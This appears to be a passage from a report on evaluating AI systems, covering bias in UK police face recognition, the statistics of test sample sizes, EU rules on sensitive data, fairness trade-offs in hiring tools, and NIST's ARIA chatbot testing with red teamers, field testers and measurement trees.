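| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
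|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black men was 0.4%, so the overall figure for Black people does not represent either men or women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software's success rate in finding volunteers in the database differed by group: 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

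The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so false positives would normally be more common at the same threshold. Its mix of people also differs from that of NPL's test database, which was deliberately balanced.

A false positive directly affects the person the software wrongly picks out of the database, rather than the unknown person in the picture, so National Physical Laboratory (NPL) staff also examined who those people would be. They estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as national arrests, White men would make up 29% of the wrong top candidates and Black women 9%, compared with 69% and 1% of arrests. NPL pointed out that the choice of people to search for can affect the balance more than the algorithm does. That is true of its examples, but the algorithm still contributes, since Black women's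 share of the wrong top candidates is about nine times their share of arrests.

#### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to trace how police responded to the bias. Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches producing a lead. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

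Those percentages include all possible matches, whether or not they were correct, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and blurred stills from security cameras would score lower, so the real loss was probably greater. To settle the argument, someone would have had to count the right and wrong candidates that each threshold removed in a sample of past cases with known outcomes.

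The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office summary narrows the range, because it says the police setting finds a true match in over 99% of cases, and NPL measured that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The summary describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

#### The regulator's complaint and the government's reply

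The findings took a long time to be published. According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), NPL shared its first results with the department in March 2024, and ministers heard of the bias that October. The department received the final report in April 2025 and published it that December.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. Even careful work by a public laboratory can leave the public uninformed if the public client decides when to publish it.

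The government replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. It reissued the training and guidance, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test of that algorithm reports that it has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups.

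Upgrading the old software might have reduced the bias sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. NPL tested only version 5.5.

The inspectors reported in November 2026, and their findings weaken the government's argument about human checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a search result is a lead, not evidence. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a result. The inspectors also found that users uploaded blurred pictures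 and pictures with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. NPL left human checking out of its test, as NIST did in 2019. Grother and colleagues noted then that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and that the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photograph can affect the result.

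In March, the ICO said in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that all police forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. In November, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would create an independent watchdog.

### How many people a test needs

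Rare errors take a lot of testing to measure. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent searches is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no errors in n searches can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. To support a claim that a group's FPIR is below 0.04%, a tester needs about 7,500 error-free searches for that group alone, whereas NPL ran 3,914 searches for all groups together.

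The searches also have to be independent, and NPL's were not, because each volunteer appeared in about ten of them. If a woman resembles someone in the database, several of her pictures are likely to produce the same false match. NPL's false positive rate of 0.04% for white volunteers has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.04 percentage points, as expected if one volunteer accounts for all the errors. None of the 86 white men produced a false positive at a threshold of 0.80. By the rule of three, that shows only that fewer than about 3.5% of such men would do so in a similar set of searches.

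The ratio between the Black and white rates, about 140 (5.5 ÷ 0.04), is therefore very imprecise. One more white volunteer with a false match could have halved it. The evidence that the rates differ is much stronger. If the groups had the same rate, a difference as large as the one NPL found would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

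n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

people in each group. For rates of 1% and 2%, that is about 2,300. Six groups would need about 14,000 volunteers, which is 35 times as many as NPL had.

NIST has an advantage in one-to-one tests because it can pair every face with every other. Ten thousand people make about 50 million pairs. Each person appears in 9,999 of them, so the pairs are not fully independent, but there are enough to measure error rates of a few in 100,000.

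Comparing many groups makes it more likely that some results are due to chance, as does scoring many models on one leaderboard. A tester can correct for this by splitting the 5% risk of error among the comparisons. With a dozen comparisons, a difference then counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.42% of the time. NPL made no such correction. With it, the finding that white volunteers had a low FPIR would still be significant, but the finding that women had a higher FPIR than men would not, since chance alone would produce a gap that large 2.5% of the time.

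A system can also pass more easily when the test is small. NPL counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is absent, not statistically significant, or of no consequence for the people affected, and a smaller test is less likely to find a statistically significant difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white volunteers, but NPL judged the variation too small to be statistically significant. A test with more volunteers might well have led to a different conclusion.

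The same caution applies to software that has passed. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises NPL's test of Corsight's software, which scans live video. NPL examined thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, and the summary reports no significant group differences at 55 and 63 but makes no such claim for 50. NPL's 2023 test of NEC's NeoFace produced eight false positives at medium thresholds, too few to establish much about any group. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who called that test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

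A tester who finds no significant difference should publish the largest difference the test could have missed. A police force could then decide whether it can accept a difference of that size.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare groups, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to. NPL asked its volunteers, who consented to further use of their pictures for this purpose. A company that already has thousands of customers usually can't easily do the same, and European law restricts its use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparisons by sex or age are easier to make.

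The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act already let companies that supply high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. The regulation's preamble mentions software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from a service.

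The permission is meant to be exceptional. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit reuse, replace names with codes or protect the data in similar ways, control and document who has access, and record why the data was necessary. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article does not require organisations to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

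These conditions suit a company that checks its own product better than they suit a public testbed. A company that relies on Article 4a apparently can't send its customers' ethnic data to an outside host for an independent test. The duty to delete also conflicts with keeping the same test set for years, which is one of the main things a public host can offer. A European testbed would probably do better to recruit consenting volunteers, as NPL did, or to bring its software to the company's data and take away only the totals.

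### Hiring tools and chatbots

Error rates are harder to compare when nobody knows the right answer. An employer that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have done the job well. It may have managers' ratings of the people it hires, but those ratings can reflect the same prejudice that the fairness test is supposed to detect, much as arrest records do in the COMPAS data.

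Reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict even when the records are perfect. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would do it well. In practice, such a gap might reflect unequal schooling. A hiring tool that accepts 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others in both groups has the same error rates for each group, but it accepts 50 people from the first and 32 from the second.

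| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Other applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Total accepted | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Share of those accepted who are good | 80% | 50% |

The tool accepts the first group more often, and its recommendations are less reliable for the second. The last row follows from

share good = t × b ÷ [t × b + f × (1 − b)]

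where b is the share of good applicants in the group, t is the share of them that the tool accepts, and f is the share of the others that it accepts. If b differs between the groups and t and f don't, the result has to differ too, unless the tool never accepts a bad applicant. To bring the second group up to 80% while still accepting 16 good applicants, the tool could accept only 4 of the other 80. Their acceptance rate would then be 5%, against 20% in the first group. An employer that wanted to accept 50 people from each group would have to take at least 30 unsuitable ones from the second.

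More accurate software reduces these conflicts but does not remove them. Even a perfect tool would accept 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters for a given decision, and that choice is partly legal and political. This problem mostly does not arise in face recognition tests, because the tester chooses how many matching and non-matching pairs to use and reports the two kinds of error separately.

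Public bodies have mostly assessed fairness in hiring by comparing acceptance rates, which doesn't require knowing who should have been accepted. Under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group may be facing discrimination if its acceptance rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, the lower acceptance rate (32%) is 64% of the higher one (50%), so the tool would fail this check even though its error rates are equal. In 2023, New York City began to enforce a law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited with a similar ratio. Such checks are easy to run, but an employer could pass by accepting people from the disadvantaged group at random. TREC's Fair Ranking track applied a related approach to search by comparing how prominently systems displayed material from different groups.

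Fairness is even harder to measure in chatbots, because their users rarely state their ethnic group and a request for career advice has many acceptable answers. A tester can send the same request under a man's name and a woman's name, but the answers will vary slightly even if the name stays the same, so the tester has to repeat each version many times to separate the effect of the name from chance. Benchmarks of stereotypes avoid open-ended answers by using multiple-choice questions, but this introduces the faults described earlier. If a chatbot does suggest nursing more often to women, the tester still has to decide how large a difference counts as unfair.

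## Testing with people

A set of stored questions doesn't capture how ordinary people use a chatbot. They leave out details, change their minds halfway through and ask things that no tester would think of. They also misread correct answers and believe wrong ones. A tester can swap the name in a request to see whether the answer changes, but this test still uses a request that the tester wrote.

A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, argue that evaluators mostly examine only the answer. For example, two chatbots might help nurses with medicine doses. A clumsy one gives a wrong dose 5% of the time, but its mistakes look so odd that nurses catch 90% of them, so they act on a wrong dose in 0.5% of cases. A fluent one is wrong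 only 2% of the time, but its mistakes look plausible and nurses catch only 30% of them, so they act on a wrong dose in 1.4% of cases. The fluent chatbot would score better on a benchmark, but nurses using it would act on nearly three times as many wrong doses.

Test sets of stored photographs also leave out failed attempts to take a picture. If a checkpoint camera often fails to photograph very tall people, its stored photographs will include few of them, and testing face recognition software on those photographs will not reveal the problem.

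Two American testbeds evaluate AI systems with volunteers. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) has them use chatbots, and the Department of Homeland Security's Maryland Test Facility has them walk up to cameras.

### What NIST asked the chatbots to do

NIST ran a pilot of ARIA in autumn 2024. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application had to handle at least one of three tasks. In *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) chose these tasks as harmless substitutes for serious risks.

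| Task | What the application should do | The risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a television series without giving away the plot | Release of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet, allergies and budget | Worse performance for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | False statements made with confidence |

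The substitutes let NIST avoid handling real personal data or bomb recipes, and NIST can reuse them for years. But developers work hard to stop chatbots from explaining how to make a bomb and have little reason to stop them from revealing how a sitcom ends, so a chatbot that leaks spoilers may still withhold dangerous information. NIST planned to check in each round how well the tasks represent the real risks.

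An application can fail a task by releasing something it should withhold or by withholding something it should release, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss television at all also fails. This avoids a loophole in BBQ's ambiguous questions, where a model can look perfectly fair by always answering "unknown".

NIST tested every application at three levels. In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal they might cook, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

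The applications stayed on their developers' servers, and NIST accessed them over the internet with logins the developers supplied. Testers all used the same NIST interface and did not know whose application they were testing. Developers had to plan for up to 2,000 exchanges per task and could not let people write the application's answers. As with any model on a company's own servers, NIST could not be sure that it was testing the version customers get. Memorised answers are less of a worry because people write new requests every time. But NIST (2025) printed all 16 scripted prompts in the pilot report and will need new ones for any future test.

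### Who did the testing

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the red teaming with NIST as an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and attacked three language models in September and October 2024. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a second exercise that October, in which red teamers attacked office software from four suppliers at a security conference.

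Kennedy's team sees public recruitment as an answer to two weaknesses of company red teams. Staff may be too similar to one another to find every kind of fault, and they tend to look for harms their employer has already listed. But people who enter a contest to attack chatbots are not a cross-section of the public, and the organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and policymakers. Such a group is acceptable for finding faults, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists. However, its success rate is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how these volunteers compare with the people who would attack a real product.

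The plan for field testing was to use volunteers from the federal government, and to pay a wider group in later rounds. These volunteers would probably include no teenagers and few people who struggle with written English, two groups that may be the most likely to misread a chatbot.

NIST has published example scores for three of the seven applications. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that these scores draw on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated conversations. The numbers are much smaller than 457 partly because the scores leave out four applications, and probably also because some people who sign up for an online contest never take part.

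### From conversations to labels

Open conversations have no answer key for automatic scoring, so NIST also used people to score them. Seven annotators read 508 conversations and made 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 concerned whether the application had broken its rules and 391 whether its answers were useful. The other 227 covered its style, the quality of its content and the way the conversation developed.

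Under the design document, annotators train on examples and must pass a test before they start. They are not told whether a conversation comes from a script, an attacker or an ordinary user, although an attacker's messages often make this clear. They judge only the words in the conversation, without guessing at anyone's intentions. When they disagree, they discuss the case, and if they still disagree, NIST keeps both answers instead of taking a majority vote. This preserves real differences of opinion, such as whether a vague hint about a character's fate counts as a spoiler.

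The pilot's two sets of annotations give quite different estimates of how often the applications failed. When first asked whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, so 29% of the definite answers were "yes". In another 111 cases they could not tell. NIST also lists a "calibrated" set of 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, or 18% "yes". The sets differ in size and may cover different conversations, so the drop does not measure how often the discussions changed annotators' minds.

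Testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they took. Field testers rated the application's answers on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate, and said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST can compare the questionnaires with the annotators' findings to look for what the August plan calls an "exposure-perception gap", where an annotator finds a spoiler or a false statement that the user did not notice.

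The television application may be an example. Field testers were asked whether it had revealed spoilers, and their typical answer corresponded to a risk score of 0.0 out of 10, the lowest possible. Annotators gave the field-test conversations a score of 3.26 for broken rules. Some testers may have missed spoilers for programmes they had never watched. The annotators may also have counted cases where the application withheld harmless information, which testers were not asked about.

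### What a measurement tree is

Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for the ARIA programme, told GovCIO Media & Research that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). NIST's alternative is the Contextual Robustness Index, a set of scores arranged in a measurement tree.

A designer builds a measurement tree by sorting the raw answers into groups, then combining those groups into larger ones until one group contains everything. The designer then gives each group a rule for summarising the groups directly below it. Formally, the tree is a pair (H, F), where H is the nested set of groups and F assigns a rule to each group.

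Suppose four answers have the values 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the designer pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 2. If every rule is the mean, the pairs score 2 and 2 and the total is 2. If every rule is the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2 and the total is 3. Because the same answers can give different totals, a reader who doesn't know the rules can learn little from a total.

A reader can start from the total and work down to see where it came from, which is the main advantage over an ordinary leaderboard score. Greenberg and colleagues also define one tree as ranking below another with the same shape and rules when every score in it is lower than or equal to the matching score in the other. This condition is demanding, so many pairs of trees will have no ranking.

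### Rebuilding the meal planner's score

NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. The meal planner was an open-source model that its developer had trained further for the task.

For the scripted prompts, annotators' answers to five questions produced five item scores: 9.00 for basic functioning, 7.00 for the quality of the response, 5.33 for broken rules, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for a second question about usefulness. The rule here is the mean:

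(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) ÷ 5 = 6.30

For red teaming, the annotators' part is 3.74, the mean of eight items, and the testers' part is 3.05, the mean of two questionnaire items. The mean of the two parts is 3.39, after rounding. For field testing, the annotators' part is 3.56, the mean of seven items, and the testers' part is 2.03, the median of five questionnaire items. The mean of these two parts is 2.80.

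The rule at the top of the tree is the maximum of the three levels, so the total is 6.30. With the mean it would have been 4.16. The other two published examples work the same way:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Total (maximum) | Total if NIST had used the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
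| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Each total comes from a different kind of testing. The travel application scored 2.88 in red teaming, the television application scored 4.29 in field testing, and the meal planner's 6.30 came from a script.

### What the maximum rule does

Schwartz and colleagues used the maximum to prevent strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another. An application with scores of 10, 1 and 1 has a mean of 4, which looks moderate even though the application failed one kind of test completely. The maximum is similar to worst-case accuracy because it measures how the application does under the least favourable of three conditions.

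But NIST applies the maximum only at the top level. Below that, it mostly takes means, so good scores can still hide bad ones. A meal planner that constantly broke its rules but did perfectly on the other four scripted questions would score 10 on one question and 0 on the rest, for an average of 2. That average would hide the failure that matters most to someone with a severe nut allergy. NIST says it intends to explore weighting items differently, which would help.

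The maximum also tends to be too high when the scores are uncertain. Suppose the true score at all three levels is 4, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the three scores will still be about 4, but the highest will average about 4.85, because the maximum rule selects the level with the largest upward error. If one level has much less data than the others, its score varies more, so it is the most likely to be highest by chance.

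Less prominent rules also affect the scores. Using the median questionnaire score rather than the mean raised the television application's total by about three-quarters of a point. Its testers gave it five questionnaire scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0. NIST took the median, 5.00, which raised the field-testing score to 4.29, and this became the total. With the mean, 3.33, field testing would have scored about 3.46, and the total would have been the red-teaming score of 3.55.

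### Eight prompts about hamburgers

The meal planner's score of 6.30 comes from the level with no human testers. NIST's script had eight prompts for this task, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Four of them were requests for a vegetarian version, a version for eight people, a version for a patient with coeliac disease, and a meal that was "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores come from small samples.

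They offer three explanations for why the script produced a much worse score than the field test. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automatic prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests. The first explanation can be checked against the published item scores. Annotators answered the same five questions about all three levels, so their answers can be compared without using the testers' opinions. The averages are 6.30 for the script, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for field testing. Annotators also found far fewer faults in the field-test conversations, so users missing faults cannot explain the gap.

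The remaining explanations are that the application handles scripts poorly, that the prompts were unrepresentative, or that the result was due to chance. The script produced a worse score for broken rules (5.33) than the red teamers (4.24), who were trying to break them. For the other two applications, red teaming produced the worse score, as expected. A few dozen more scripted conversations about other meals would probably have settled the question with little extra work.

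Some of the other items look doubtful as well. For giving superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Applications doing different jobs would be unlikely to score so alike. The scores may reflect how the annotators used the scale, or how NIST converted their answers, more than what the applications did. They were also based on little data, because annotators made only 65 annotations about content in the whole pilot. The design sends only conversations with a broken rule to the annotators who judge content and style, so these scores may describe conversations that had already gone wrong.

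#### No margin of error

NIST gave no margin of error for any of these scores, and with 19 field testers the margins must be wide. If 4 of 19 people received a recipe containing something they couldn't eat, the observed rate would be 21%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 46%. With 3,000 people, the same rate would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Greenberg and colleagues are considering bootstrapping, in which the tester draws a new sample of conversations at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole tree. After several thousand rounds, the spread of the totals shows how much they depend on which conversations were in the sample. This would work with any set of rules, including the maximum. It would not correct for a script that covers only barbecues, because every new sample would also be about barbecues.

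For these reasons, NIST warns readers not to compare the three applications. Greenberg's team says that trees without uncertainty estimates are better for describing a model than for ranking it against others. Each example also concerns a different task, so 2.88 for travel and 6.30 for meals do not show that the travel application is better made.

Their own definition would not allow a ranking even if the tasks had been the same, because it requires every score for one application to be at least as low as the other's. The travel application has a lower total than the meal planner and a lower score at every level, but its field-testing score for broken rules is higher (3.42 against 2.50).

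### What the pilot left out

The design document proposed four dimensions for the pilot, including safety, validity and reliability, and fairness. The published trees cover only validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application dependably does what its users need. NIST matched the questions to this dimension after testing ended, and says it can do so during the design stage in future. That would be better, because anyone who chooses the questions after testing can see which ones make the results look good.

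Field testers in the pilot also said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal and whether they trusted the application, but the pilot's scores don't use these responses. The five questionnaire items in the published trees are about helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and broken rules. Finding out whether people would act on an answer is one of the main reasons to involve them in testing.

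Fairness had a larger place in the early plans. The June version of *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) included a research question about whether demographic groups differed in the information they received from a chatbot and in how they perceived it. The August version dropped this question but still included testers' demographic details among the data to collect.

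The meal planner was supposed to represent differences in performance between groups, and it could if NIST compared how often the application breaks the rules for people who keep kosher, people who eat halal food and people with no restrictions. But the published score combines all the groups, and the pilot was far too small for such a comparison. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 40% takes about 79 people in each group, and smaller differences take many more.

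The August plan was for the full programme to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers, with a first full evaluation in spring 2025. The report on the pilot did not appear until November 2025, and it described the scoring method as still under development.

On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. According to NIST's *Search Publications by* page, it outlines the components for evaluating an AI application in the ARIA style. A manual lets other organisations run such tests themselves, which costs NIST much less than recruiting thousands of people. A hospital could test a chatbot on its own patients and choose scoring rules that penalise a missed allergy more than an outdated recipe. However, as with the custom tests that Huang proposed, two hospitals' totals would be hard to compare.

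### Cameras and volunteers in Maryland

In 2022, 575 volunteers tested cameras at a mock checkpoint in the Maryland Test Facility. The Department of Homeland Security tests whole systems there, including the camera, the software and how people use them, such as whether they can work out where to stand. The results are much easier to judge than a conversation with a chatbot because the testers know who each volunteer is and can check whether the system identified that person.

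For a system that has to photograph people before it can recognise them,

success rate = share of people it photographs usably × share of those it matches correctly

Suppose the matching software correctly identifies 99% of people in each of two groups when it has a usable picture, but the camera gets a usable picture of 98% of one group and 88% of the other. The overall success rates are about 97% and 87%. A test on stored photographs would give 99% for both groups and would not show the difference.

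The 2022 test combined four camera systems with ten matching algorithms, giving 40 results. A camera that does badly with all ten algorithms is probably the cause of the poor results, as is an algorithm that does badly with all four cameras. If the test had instead used 40 finished products from 40 companies, it would have been harder to tell whether the camera or the algorithm was the cause.

An earlier test there, in 2018, looked closely at skin tone. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues analysed how 11 commercial camera systems performed with 363 volunteers. They measured how much light each person's face reflected, and recorded age, sex, height and whether the person wore glasses. They then put every system's pictures through the same matching algorithm, so any difference between the systems came from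 how they took the pictures.

Volunteers with darker skin took longer to get through the camera systems and had lower similarity scores when the software compared two pictures of the same person. Skin reflectance had a stronger overall effect than any other characteristic, and it predicted the results better than volunteers' self-reported race. However, its effect on similarity scores varied between systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. A buyer could therefore reduce the gap by choosing a better camera, without waiting for a better algorithm.

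Lower similarity scores do not always cause errors. If the threshold is 0.5 and a group's typical score drops from 0.9 to 0.8, almost everyone in the group still gets through. The drop matters more when the operator raises the threshold to keep out impostors, or when the lighting is poor.

A few hundred volunteers are enough to find problems that affect several people in a hundred, but false matches are usually too rare to find in a test of this size, so NIST's tests on stored photographs remain necessary. Volunteers also know that they are in a test and face no consequences if the camera fails, so they may stand still for longer than a traveller with two children and a flight to catch.

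## How the tests themselves are validated

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its host recruits volunteers, hides its data and counts the errors for every group. In aviation, engineers have to show that the tools they use to build and test flight electronics are fit for the job, a practice called tool qualification. Chuck Howell of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, described this practice to AI testers at NIST's 2021 workshop. He added that tools for explaining a model's decisions often fail when someone examines them this closely.

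Suppose a public agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and a testbed host builds a test of whether the chatbot serves non-native English speakers as well as native speakers. Validating that test takes seven steps, from defining "as well as" to having another laboratory repeat the work.

### Defining what the test measures

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework that social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy. It has four levels:

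| Level | What it contains | For the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the idea | Correct advice, plain wording, politeness, successful claims |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, with things to count | Given the same circumstances, both groups are equally likely to learn the right next step |
| Measurement instruments | The means of counting | Test cases, volunteers, marking instructions, a scoring formula |
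| Measurements | The results | For example, 86% and 72% |

Wallach and colleagues illustrate the framework with text that demeans social groups. A tester would choose the groups, list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and count how often each appears. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a vague idea to an instrument. CrowS-Pairs gave its crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a factually true generalisation counted.

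The benefits test has at least two parts, because the chatbot has to give the right answer and the user has to understand it. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time for both native and non-native speakers, a test that scored only its answers would show no gap between the groups. But if native speakers understand 95% of the right answers and non-native speakers only 80%, then about 86% of native speakers and 72% of non-native speakers learn what to do.

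The host also has to decide whether to compare real conversations or give both groups the same invented cases. Non-native speakers may have more complicated cases, since residence status can affect what they may claim. Comparing real conversations would include that extra difficulty, while using the same invented cases would remove it. Either choice is defensible, but they measure different things. Claimants' groups can join this debate without reading code, which Wallach and colleagues consider a major advantage of settling the definition first. The host in this example chooses the same invented cases for everyone.

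### Checking the content

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the important parts of its construct and nothing else. Caseworkers can check the official answers against the current rules, and language teachers can check whether the messages contain mistakes that learners really make. People who have claimed benefits in their second language may notice problems that both groups missed. In Wallach's example, disabled people might point out that the list of demeaning patterns omits calling them "inspirational".

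When public institutes tested chatbots together, they learned how important it is to check test prompts for each language and country. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second joint exercise, which tested whether two models' safeguards against harmful requests worked in ten languages. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team handling Cantonese noted that it had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested misuse there. The Farsi annotator warned that the translators had used formal Farsi, although native speakers may write to a chatbot quite differently.

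A benefits test would have a similar fault if its designers made "non-native" messages by deleting words from correct English. The host could instead give volunteers the facts of a case in their own language and ask them to type the question in English.

### Checking that results repeat

Somebody now has to decide whether each answer is right. Suppose two caseworkers independently mark the same 100 answers:

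| | Second caseworker: right | Second caseworker: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker: right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First caseworker: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each marks 90% of the answers right, so they would agree on about 82 even if they marked at random in those proportions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

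kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The caseworkers usually agree about good answers, but the test is meant to find wrong ones, and they agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked wrong.

The host should calculate kappa separately for each group of users. If markers find non-native speakers' conversations harder to follow, their marks could show a false gap between groups or hide a real one. One precaution is to show markers the facts of the case and the chatbot's answer, but not the user's message.

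Using different annotators for different languages can cause the same problem. In the ten-language exercise, a model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought them detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. The remainder, up to a fifth, may come from the annotators and could obscure a small gap between groups. Korean annotators sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each, which made it impossible to calculate agreement between annotators.

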